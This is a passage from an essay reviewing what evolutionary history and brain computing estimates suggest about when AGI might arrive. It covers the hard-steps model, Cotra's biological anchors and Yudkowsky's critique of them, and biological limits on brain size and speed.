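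This happens because a hard step has a tiny and nearly constant chance of happening at any moment. Call that chance per unit of time λ. The probability density for n hard steps to happen on one particular set of dates is then close to λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ, whatever the dates are. So among the planets that succeed, all sets of dates in the right order are about equally likely, and on average the steps are evenly spaced. The λs determine how many planets succeed, but they have almost no effect on when the steps happen there. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the formula:

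average date of step m = m × T / (n + 1)

Carter assumed a habitable period of 10 billion years, which places humans slightly before the halfway point and fits a single hard step. Later work suggests that the brightening Sun will end complex life on Earth in about a billion years. If the habitable period is 5.7 billion years, humans arrived 80% of the way through, and four hard steps fit best.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, estimated how improbable four evolutionary steps were: the origin of life, of complex cells, of sexual reproduction and of human intelligence. To represent ignorance about each step's average waiting time, they gave equal prior probability to every order of magnitude from 10^−14 to 10^10 billion years. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record, correcting for the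 fact that observers exist only on planets where all the steps happen while the planet is still habitable.

The update lowered the probability that intelligence has more than a 1% chance of evolving on a planet like Earth from 18% to between 0.03% and 0.3%, depending on the exact dates. The fossils are strong evidence against waiting times much shorter than those on Earth, but not against very long ones. This is because, on the planets where an extremely improbable step happens at all, it happens at about the same time as a moderately improbable one.

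The dates are evidence that intelligence isn't very easy to evolve, but they don't show whether it is rare or astronomically rare, so the calculation's answer to that question depends on the prior. In a version with three steps, if no step's average waiting time can exceed about 16 billion years, there is a 50% probability that the chance of intelligence evolving is above 1%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a cap unrealistically low because some steps may have needed a precise combination of rare events. They may be right, but this is a judgement about biochemistry rather than a result from the fossil record. They also acknowledge that SIA, if correct, would overturn their conclusion.

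### Was Earth simply not ready?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, offer an explanation for humans' late arrival that needs no hard steps. Carter saw no particular reason for a long delay, but Mills and colleagues reply that geologists can easily think of one, the lack of oxygen. Judging by the highest-altitude permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of Earth's history. If complex cells and animals also had to wait for the right conditions, humans came late because the planet changed slowly.

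Mills and colleagues also doubt that the supposed hard steps happened only once. A step may look unique because other lineages that took it died out, or because the first lineage to take it kept others from doing so. For example, complex cells turned a captured photosynthetic bacterium into a permanent part of themselves more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar 90 to 140 million years ago. If *Paulinella* had lived in the distant past and gone extinct, nobody would recognise it as a second case. Mills and colleagues think human intelligence might also only look unique, since other species have most of its ingredients and modern humans may have driven rival hominins to extinction.

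Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and its defenders have adapted it. Watson adds a delay after each step, because the next one can't happen while the planet is still changing. With 1.5 billion years of such delays, the best fit falls from four hard steps to between two and three. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a response to Mills and colleagues, finds that roughly three to nine hard steps fit most of the facts, or fewer if part of the time was delay. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which two transitions had to wait for oxygen. This made fast rates more probable, but over 60% of the probability remained on chances below one in 10^12.

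Astronomers may eventually help settle whether evolution involved hard steps. Watson proposes that oxygen-producing photosynthesis was one. If so, telescopes will almost certainly find no other planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres maintained by life. If there are no hard steps, most long-lived planets with life should develop such atmospheres.

For AI, the most important disagreement is about the last step, the emergence of humans. Watson counts it as a hard step because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. This is a good objection to the oxygen explanation, which accounts for the absence of humans before 400 million years ago but not for the long wait afterwards. Still, we can't tell from a single late arrival whether the wait was due to luck, the slow growth of brains or the lack of any advantage in being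 that clever.

Shulman and Bostrom use the model more modestly, to estimate a limit on the number of hard steps. If there had been many, the last would probably have come very close to the end of the habitable period. With seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, only 21% of the planets that evolve intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. So there were probably fewer than eight, and ordinary evolution produced everything else. They also infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has happened in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

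*Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) weakens this inference. If disasters can undo a step, and they harm complex life more than simple life, the steps will tend to bunch towards the present. Some of the growth in complexity over the last 500 million years could then be due to hard steps that nobody has identified. Shulman and Bostrom had expected such setbacks to make only a modest difference at plausible rates of catastrophe.

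The paper concludes that SIA strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, while SSA gives it mixed, perhaps moderate, support. That seems about right for the period after the first nervous systems, for which octopuses, crows and elephants provide fairly good evidence. It's too generous if it's meant to cover the whole history of life, because a single early accident could have been arbitrarily improbable.

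### From evolution to engineering

AGI could be easy to build even if intelligent life is extremely rare. Of the four transitions that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues studied, only the last has much to do with thinking. Engineers don't need to invent the cell or sexual reproduction, and, as Shulman notes, they already have computers. If intelligent life is rare because life itself rarely begins, that doesn't make AGI harder to build.

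Shulman identifies three possibilities that remain under SSA. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from something like a flatworm. There may be a hard step between clever animals and people. Or the neurons of our distant ancestor may, by luck, have been unusually good at scaling up. The last two would be worse news for engineers, but they can still study the results of either accident, using neurons in living animals and the products of human thought. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest, for example, that human language may have required an improbable combination of mutations. If so, an AI system that learns from human writing starts with something that evolution produced only by luck. This would help less if the lucky mutations produced a better way of learning, because human writing doesn't contain the mechanism that people use to learn.

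Luck matters most for anyone who hopes to produce AGI by simulating natural selection. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets with life, a single faithful simulation of Earth's history would probably fail, and the engineer would need enough computing power for about a million attempts. Other methods don't require so many attempts. People have built supersonic aircraft and nuclear reactors, which evolution never produced, so engineers can solve problems that are very hard for natural selection.

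The evolutionary record gives little reason to expect AI progress to stop at the human level. If the first species that can build a technological civilisation soon prevents others from doing so, observers will usually belong to a species that has only just become clever enough. Human intelligence would then be close to the minimum that such a civilisation requires, which could be far below the maximum possible.

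## Brain measurements as estimates of the computing needed

Several researchers have used measurements of the brain, such as the number of neurons and the timing of their signals, to estimate how much computing AGI needs. Forecasters call these estimates biological anchors. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

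Running a system and training it require very different amounts of computing. A running system needs a certain number of FLOP/s. Training adjusts the system on many examples until it performs well, which takes a large total number of FLOP because the system has to run many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for instance, trained on about 5 million games of Go. When early forecasters compared computers with brains, they considered only the computing needed to run a system.

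### How fast is a brain?

For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts about how much computing power it would take to run a system as capable as the human brain. He did this for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when AI might match human abilities. He compares the problem to planning a bridge when you have only ever seen one. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but not how few would do. Likewise, a figure taken from the brain estimates how much computing power would be enough, given the right software.

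Carlsmith puts the most weight on counting signals. A brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. He thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, which is slower than many earlier estimates assumed. This gives the number of signals that cross synapses:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 per second = 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second

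In a very simple model, computing each signal's effect on the receiving neuron takes about one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP in case the real effect is more complicated, so the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. That range also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires.

The count leaves out slower chemical signals, electric fields and cells other than neurons. Carlsmith accepts that these may matter but doubts they would add much to the total, since most are slower, less precise or less common than ordinary signals. Learning is a bigger uncertainty. Applying a detailed artificial-network model of a single neuron to the whole brain could also imply a figure of about 10^21 FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and many do overlapping work, so modeling each one may be unnecessary. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing.

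He also scales up from parts of the brain whose work computers can partly reproduce. Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10^9 calculations per second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. The brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. But the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changing light. Artificial networks that predict its output more fully may need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and scaling these up by the same factors gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

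Carlsmith starts from EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts images into categories using about 10^9 FLOP per image. At ten images a second, roughly as fast as people can recognise them, it needs 10^10 FLOP/s. He assumes that fully matching human performance would take 100 times as much, and that sorting images occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith describes his inputs here as "very made-up".

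The remaining methods use energy and communication. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so an ideal computer with the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. The brain's work could require more than this, because a brain might compute without erasing many bits. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, loosely compared how fast information moves around the brain and around a V100, a graphics chip that performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and found that the chip did at least as well. The research group AI Impacts used another measure of communication, which implies 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

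Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. The methods agree only loosely, and a different scaling factor can change some of the estimates a thousandfold. Even so, the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, 400 times his central figure. Hardware speed was therefore probably no longer what prevented AGI, though he stresses that the software could still be extremely hard to create.

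### A lifetime of computing

To estimate the training cost, the simplest approach is to treat growing up as a training run. A person reaches the age of 30 after about 10^9 seconds, so:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Developers passed this lifetime anchor several years ago. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train its language model PaLM (2022). It estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 (2023) and 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 (2025), or about 20 and 500 times the computation in a human lifetime.

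The date when AI training matches a lifetime of brain computation depends on the brain estimate, though. If the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10^22 FLOP, and training GPT-3 had already taken more than that in 2020. At 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, more than GPT-4's training used but less than Grok 4's. At 10^21 FLOP/s, it comes to 10^30 FLOP, and developers would still need thousands of times more compute to match it.

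If the central figure is about right, then a training run that used as much computing as a human upbringing was not enough to produce AGI with the methods of 2022 or 2023. GPT-4 scored only 27 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. This is evidence against the idea that AGI is easy once there is enough computing, and it makes McCarthy's 1976 complaint that the field lacked knowledge as well as speed more plausible. It doesn't prove that AGI needs more than 10^24 FLOP, because a better method might learn as much from that amount as a child does.

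Few forecasters had relied on the plain calculation. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, included a lifetime anchor in her 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. According to Epoch AI's summary, her inputs gave about 10^27 FLOP, and she raised this to 10^28, partly because engineered products tend to be less efficient than their natural equivalents. She also raised it because the lower figure implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's would be enough to transform the world. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had not had that effect.

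### What children and models learn from

Language models also use their computing very differently from children. An adult reads three or four words a second, so someone who read nonstop for 10^9 seconds would get through about 3.5 billion words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. That is roughly 11 trillion words, about 3,000 times as many as the nonstop reader would get through. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 130 million by the age of 18, less than 1/80,000 of the amount Llama 3 was trained on.

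The gap looks smaller, or even reverses, if one counts all sensory input. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre carried one bit a second, two eyes would deliver about 2 × 10^15 bits in 10^9 seconds, several times the information in 15 trillion tokens. But much of this input is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to talk and reason, so the volume of visual data probably doesn't explain how people manage with so few words.

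Inheritance may explain more of the gap between a childhood and a model's training. Evolution shaped a newborn's brain over a very long time, whereas a new language model starts from random numbers. On this view, a model's training should be compared with a childhood plus some share of evolution. But the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, much less than a large model's file, so whatever people inherit must be compact. It could be a better way of learning, which engineers might discover without repeating evolution.

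If data rather than computing is scarce, all the anchors could be too optimistic. Readers argued about this in the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), a defence of Cotra's report by Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy. One reader pointed out that GPT-3's developers were lucky, because people had already written an enormous amount of text and predicting the next word turned out to be useful training. Nobody knew what material would teach the rest of general intelligence. Another reader replied that companies can buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computing for one model could spend a tenth as much to employ 2,000 professionals, at $100,000 a year each, to produce training material for five years. The first reader answered that this works for translations or captioned videos, but that good examples of the hardest work are very hard to make.

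Developers have bought a great deal of data since then, and models have improved. This supports the second reader's view that the shortage wouldn't stop progress soon, but buying more data doesn't make models learn more like children.

### From one brain to a forecast

Cotra wanted to know when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. This isn't quite the same as AGI, since a system could transform the economy and still lack some human abilities. She estimated how much computing the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. She used six comparisons with biology, called anchors, because nobody knew which one was right.

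Three of her anchors assume a neural network that does about as much computing as a brain for the same amount of data. The network's size then determines how many examples it needs, according to the regular patterns that researchers had found in smaller networks. The cost of training is approximately:

FLOP per second of human-equivalent experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

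The middle term is the effective horizon length, Cotra's name for the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse. This is very short for a model that predicts the next word, but it might be years for a model that learns to run companies, because the results of a business decision can take that long to appear. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty, and she used separate anchors for horizons of up to 17 minutes, up to 12 days and up to 32 years.

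Her genome anchor also assumes brain-like computing, but with only as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes. Training such a system would resemble evolution, and each training example would last years. The table gives the median estimates and weights that Epoch AI reports.

| Anchor | What it compares training with | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
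| Lifetime | A person growing up, to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A search over genome-sized designs | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within weeks to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

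Cotra assigned the last 10% to the possibility that every anchor was much too low. She then estimated what developers could afford. In her model, the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold, and better algorithms halve the computing required every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. This gave a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and she rounded her median to 2050.

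The weights given to the anchors are judgements, and the anchors differ by a factor of 10^13. Scott Alexander's blog retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that this mattered less than it seems, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the forecast. If so, the calculations about genomes and worms mainly made the forecast look better supported than it was.

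Alexander also considers the shortest horizon refuted, because AI systems can now do tasks that take people seconds or even hours and we still don't have AGI. But the length of the tasks a model can complete is different from the time it must wait for feedback in training. Models that learned largely by predicting the next word can now do tasks that take people hours, which suggests that training with quick feedback teaches more than Cotra feared.

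### The cost of re-running evolution

The evolution anchor requires the most computing because it assumes that engineers know almost nothing about how to design a mind. Shulman and Bostrom considered a computer that could replay the evolution of nervous systems in one year. They assumed that 10^25 neurons were alive at any time for a billion years. The computer would have to run a billion times faster than nature, which is equivalent to simulating 10^34 neurons at normal speed. They estimated that this would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s.

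Most of that range comes from how much detail a simulated neuron needs. Divided by 10^34, the top figure is 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. The bottom figure is one operation per neuron every 17 minutes, which is implausible unless a much coarser model can replace whole groups of neurons. Carlsmith's range of 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron would give a total of 10^36 to 10^40 FLOP/s. Even the low end would require a computer at least a billion billion times faster than Fugaku.

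Engineers wouldn't have to copy natural selection so closely. Animals succeed by resisting disease and breeding quickly as well as by being intelligent, but a programmer could select for intelligence alone and abandon failures early. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a well-designed search might reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they can't say which. If the original requirement is 10^38 FLOP/s, a cut of 5 orders of magnitude leaves the task far out of reach, while a cut of 25 would let a single graphics chip finish it within a year.

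The estimate covers only the neurons. Simulating their environment, including weather, predators and prey, could also take a lot of computing. If intelligence arises so rarely that the engineers need a million runs, the total rises by another six orders of magnitude.

Cotra's version assumes about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm with a few hundred neurons. Karnofsky notes that even this anchor, taken alone, implies about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century in her model. That result depends on decades of falling prices and better algorithms. It also assumes that researchers will learn to use computing at least as well as natural selection did. This assumption restates the premise about engineers in the argument from problem difficulty.

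### How the forecasts turned out

Moravec's later forecasts show how the method performed before anyone counted the computing needed for training. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) recounts that Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* put the brain at 10^13 operations per second and predicted human-level AI around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. By 1998 he had raised his estimate for the brain to about 10^14, and he expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. His hardware forecasts were fairly accurate. Supercomputers passed 10^13 before 2010, and the V100 GPU reached 10^14 for about $10,000, but human-level AI didn't arrive with the supercomputers.

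The inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that matching a brain would take 2 × 10^16 operations per second, and that a $1,000 computer would do this in 2023. At the V100 GPU's 2020 price, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP/s, which was about 2,000 times too slow with three years left. It is too early to judge his prediction of human-level AI in 2029.

Alexander reports that in 2022 Cotra brought her median forecast forward to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of her model in which AI speeds up AI research, and it moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data and found that effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the factor of about 3.6 that Cotra and Davidson had expected. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

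They had predicted spending and prices quite well. Most of the error was in algorithms, which became about 3 times as efficient each year rather than the predicted 1.3 times. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She suspected that progress on a transformative task would be slower, so she lengthened the halving time to two or three years. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, so she adjusted in the wrong direction. Even without the adjustment, her estimate would have been too low, because halving every 16 months makes algorithms only 1.7 times as efficient each year. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

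The correction changes estimates of how close developers are to her anchors, which she stated in terms of 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have improved by a factor of 3 a year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is ten times her lifetime anchor and about a thousandth of her short-horizon one. If they have improved by a factor of only 1.3 a year, it was equivalent to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, less than any of her anchors.

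With the corrected inputs, Davidson's model gives 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging, because one or two better numbers in 2020 would have produced a forecast that looks reasonable today. But it looks reasonable only in the sense that it matches what many forecasters now believe. AGI hasn't arrived, so we can't yet tell whether either 2030 or 2050 is right. People using the model have also reached very different dates. Karnofsky's own median was 40 years away, while several people he knew drew on the same report and chose 15 years or less.

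### Do brains and machines use computing in comparable ways?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thinks the whole method is misguided. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing AGI requires given that knowledge, and that forecasters can extrapolate only the first. The brain is a single data point about how much computing natural selection needed, with methods very different from ours, and the amount engineers will need keeps changing as they learn more.

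Yudkowsky argues that the brain's computing power is of little use for predicting when AGI will arrive, and he draws an analogy with its energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks they use computing just as differently, and that people take the computing comparison seriously only because they know less about it.

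Karnofsky replies that he would take watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if it started succeeding at tasks such as vision and speech as its power use approached the brain's, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computing meets these conditions fairly well. This is a good reply to the analogy, because people have observed the link between computing and performance in AI systems, and that link doesn't depend on any theory of the brain. The match with animals is much looser. Yudkowsky notes that if equal computing meant equal ability, the supercomputers of his day should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders.

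Yudkowsky also objects to treating a biological estimate as equally likely to be too high or too low. Researchers rarely forget what they have learned, so the computing required by the most efficient known way to build a mind can only fall. A forecaster in 2006 who expected AGI to take as much computing as evolution, about 10^43 operations, should have known the figure was too high, even without knowing which better method would be found.

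In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of Cotra's report but still finds it useful. He reasons that if developers could afford to build AGI by a known but expensive route in 2050, they will probably have built it by then, through that route or a cheaper one. Cotra reasoned the same way, though she treated 2050 as a central estimate because other obstacles might cause delays.

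This kind of upper bound holds only if the compute-heavy route leads to AGI, and Yudkowsky doubted that it did. In 2021 he suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about what he imagined GPT-4 would be. Developers have since got much further with neural networks that descend from that design. Alexander thinks no change of method since then is big enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected, not even letting models compute for longer before they answer, which developers began to do in 2024. Others think this is just the sort of change Yudkowsky meant. Either way, the route has worked better than he expected, although nobody has yet reached AGI by it.

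On forecasting dates, Yudkowsky has the stronger case. Cotra's forecast failed because of its estimate of how fast knowledge about algorithms would grow, which he had called hard to graph and which no brain measurement could supply. He also noticed that her median was exactly 30 years away. According to a half-serious rule attributed to Charles Platt, every forecast puts human-level AI at that distance. Karnofsky answers that past forecasts fit the rule only loosely, and that "a few decades" may have been a sensible answer for a long time. He finds Moravec's 1988 forecast impressive when judged against his own median of about 2060.

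Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree more about how far the brain's computing power is above the minimum needed for human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky is confident that a skilled enough designer could build a human-level mind that uses fewer FLOP/s than the brain. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain must do billions of things at once, while a fast chip can also carry out long sequences of steps, each depending on the one before. Karnofsky doesn't dispute that this is possible in principle, but if AGI arrives in the coming decades, he wouldn't bet on its software being more than 100 times as efficient as the brain's. If Yudkowsky is right, a computer that matches the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s could run something considerably more capable than a person.

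## Why human brains are no larger or faster

Human brains tripled in size over about 3 million years and then stopped growing. If they stopped because more intelligence brings little benefit, machines may also level off near the human level. But if they stopped because larger brains need more food, the birth canal is too narrow or nerve fibres are slow, then the limit is biological and machines needn't share it.

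### Energy, birth and wiring

The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, according to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*. A gorilla has about 30 billion neurons, compared with 86 billion in a person, and already has to eat for about eight hours a day. Cooked food yields more calories than raw food, which may be how our ancestors got enough energy for the extra neurons.

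The human brain needs only 15 to 20 watts. Developers are investing in data centres that draw a gigawatt, as much power as 50 million brains. The owners of machines can buy more energy for them, whereas an animal can eat only a limited amount in a day.

Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, doubts that energy or birth sets the maximum size of the brain. He reports that heat and energy alone probably wouldn't prevent growth until the brain was at least ten times its present size, because the heart and blood vessels could evolve to supply it. Primates with larger brains have also adapted to the demands of reproduction through single births, longer childhoods and later maturity. However, the drawbacks of a larger brain can stop its growth long before they make growth impossible. A wider pelvis would make birth safer but walking less efficient, and natural selection produces a compromise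 between the two.

Hofman thinks the main limit is wiring. If every unit in a network connects to every other, U units need U × (U − 1) connections, so 10 units need 90 and 20 units need 380. Brains avoid most of these connections by linking each unit to only some of the others, but as brains get larger, the wiring still grows faster than the rest of the brain. The white matter, which consists mainly of long-range fibres, takes up 9% of the brain in a pygmy marmoset and about 35% in a person. Hofman predicts that it would fill about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres. Longer fibres also delay signals, and using thicker fibres to speed them up takes even more room.

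Hofman calculates that processing capacity would peak at a brain size of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, compared with 1,350 for a human brain. Beyond that, the outer cortex would keep growing, but the regions beneath it would shrink and the brain would become worse at combining information. Hofman concludes that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. But growing to the peak size would be almost as large a step, proportionally, as the one from a chimpanzee's brain to ours, so his own figures suggest more room than that. He also extrapolates the peak from existing primates, and it applies only to brains built on the same plan.

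Machines have wiring problems too, but their signals travel much faster than nerve impulses. The fastest nerve fibres take 1 to 5 milliseconds to carry a signal across the cortex. In one millisecond, light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres, so a machine the size of a small country could have delays no longer than a brain's. This advantage shrinks if the machine also runs faster than a brain. In a chip that completes a step every nanosecond, a signal can travel only about 20 centimetres per step. A machine can therefore be far larger than a brain or far faster, but one that is both will spend much of its time waiting for signals from distant parts.

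The firing rate of neurons is another limit that machines don't share. Hofman cites an estimate that the brain's fibres can sustain an average of only about 7 signals a second, because each signal uses energy. Chips run billions of cycles a second.

### A large primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Primates pack neurons more densely than most other mammals, which helps to explain why elephants aren't cleverer than people even though their brains weigh three times as much. An elephant's cortex has about 5.6 billion neurons, and a person's has about 16 billion.

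If Herculano-Houzel is right, much of the difference between monkeys and people came from having more of the same parts. That would encourage engineers who hope to reach AGI by enlarging existing systems. But neuron counts don't show how the parts are connected. Hofman notes that the human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, differs from that of other apes more in organisation than in relative size.

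Natural selection may not have favoured large brains for their own sake. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven human-like species. In the model, brains grow because the genes that enlarge them also affect the ovaries, and selection acts on the ovaries. This happens only under certain conditions, including a difficult environment. A model could reproduce these sizes without capturing what caused them, but if this one is correct, human brain size is partly a by-product and there is little reason to treat it as the best size for thinking.

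### Would a better brain be worse at something else?

Researchers have improved the memory of mice by making them produce more of a certain brain receptor. The change seems simple, yet no wild population is known to have it. If better memory were always useful, natural selection should have produced it already, so it probably has drawbacks.

Some of these drawbacks come from biology. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man called Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limits but who had trouble recognising faces. He remembered each changing expression and couldn't pick out the features that stayed the same. Drugs that improve attention tend to help people who start with low ability, but make little difference to others or even worsen their performance. In one experiment, the stimulant modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs.

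Other costs come from the task. Suppose a person gains F(t) by working on something for t seconds, with each extra second bringing less than the one before, and then needs T seconds to switch to something else. Her average gain per second is F(t) / (t + T), which is highest when:

F′(t) = F(t) / (t + T)

She should stop when F′(t), the rate at which she is still gaining, has fallen to her overall average rate. If F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t) and switching takes 5 seconds, she should stop after about 2.9 seconds. A drug that kept her focused for 10 seconds at a time would cut her average rate of gain by more than a third.

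A machine faces the second kind of cost as much as a person does, because any agent with limited time has to decide when to give up on an approach. This limits how much focus is useful, but a machine that achieves more each second will still do better overall. A machine need not face the biological costs, because engineers can add memory to a computer without making it worse at recognising faces, or use separate systems for the two jobs. So even if the human mind is close to the best compromise for a primate, a machine could be better at both of the abilities being traded off.

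### Ten bits a second

People also act on information remarkably slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measured this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. A fast typist who copies two words a second, at five characters a word, therefore produces:

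2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Slow fingers don't seem to explain the typist's low rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it without looking. One record holder took in the arrangement, about 65 bits, in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. Rates for other activities range from 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects. The colour-sensing cells in one eye can transmit over a billion bits a second, about 100 million times the typist's rate.

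Zheng and Meister link this gap to the fact that people pursue only one line of thought at a time. They don't think noisy or duplicated neurons can explain it. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a great advantage. One explanation is that early brains existed to steer an animal towards food, and an animal can move in only one direction at a time. If that is why human thought is serial, the limit is an accident of our evolutionary history, and machines needn't share it.

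The main criticism is that the figure leaves out some of what the brain does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, similarly points out that the Rubik's cube count includes the decision to turn a face, but not the control of the fingers, the grip or the corrections by touch. Jiang also considers it an open question whether people have faster inner planning that never shows in their behaviour.

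Even if the figure is right, it measures the rate of choices, not their quality. A grandmaster who spends five minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits in 300 seconds, or less than 0.02 bits a second. The typist's rate is hundreds of times higher, but choosing the move takes much harder thinking. Zheng and Meister's measurements therefore don't imply their prediction that machines will excel at every human task simply because computing power keeps doubling. By their method, a language model that writes 50 words a second produces 250 bits a second, whether or not what it writes is true.

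### Speed, numbers and quality of thought

According to Genewein and colleagues, digital systems have advantages that grow with computing power. They can take in and produce information faster than humans, think faster, and hold far more in memory. They can move between computers. Their owners can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and share what one copy learns with the others.

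The most important difference between brains and computers may be that computers can copy what they learn. By Zheng and Meister's estimate, a person who absorbed 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. A computer can send that much to another in about half a minute over a gigabit connection. People have to teach each skill again to every new learner.

Most of these advantages affect how fast a system thinks or how many copies of it can work at once. A mind that ran 1,000 times as fast as a person's could do a century of thinking in five weeks. It would reach the same conclusions as the person sooner, but it would still have to wait for experiments and other people.

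Running many copies of an AI system helps most when their attempts vary and a correct answer is easy to recognise. If a system has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, 500 attempts give it a 99% chance of finding one. If it has no chance of finding the proof, more attempts make no difference. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so running a thousand of them may add little.

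Larger working memory is the item on the list most likely to improve the quality of a single system's thought, since a person may miss a connection between facts that she can't hold in mind together. Nobody knows how much it would help. A system that can hold a whole library in memory may still fail to notice that two facts are connected.

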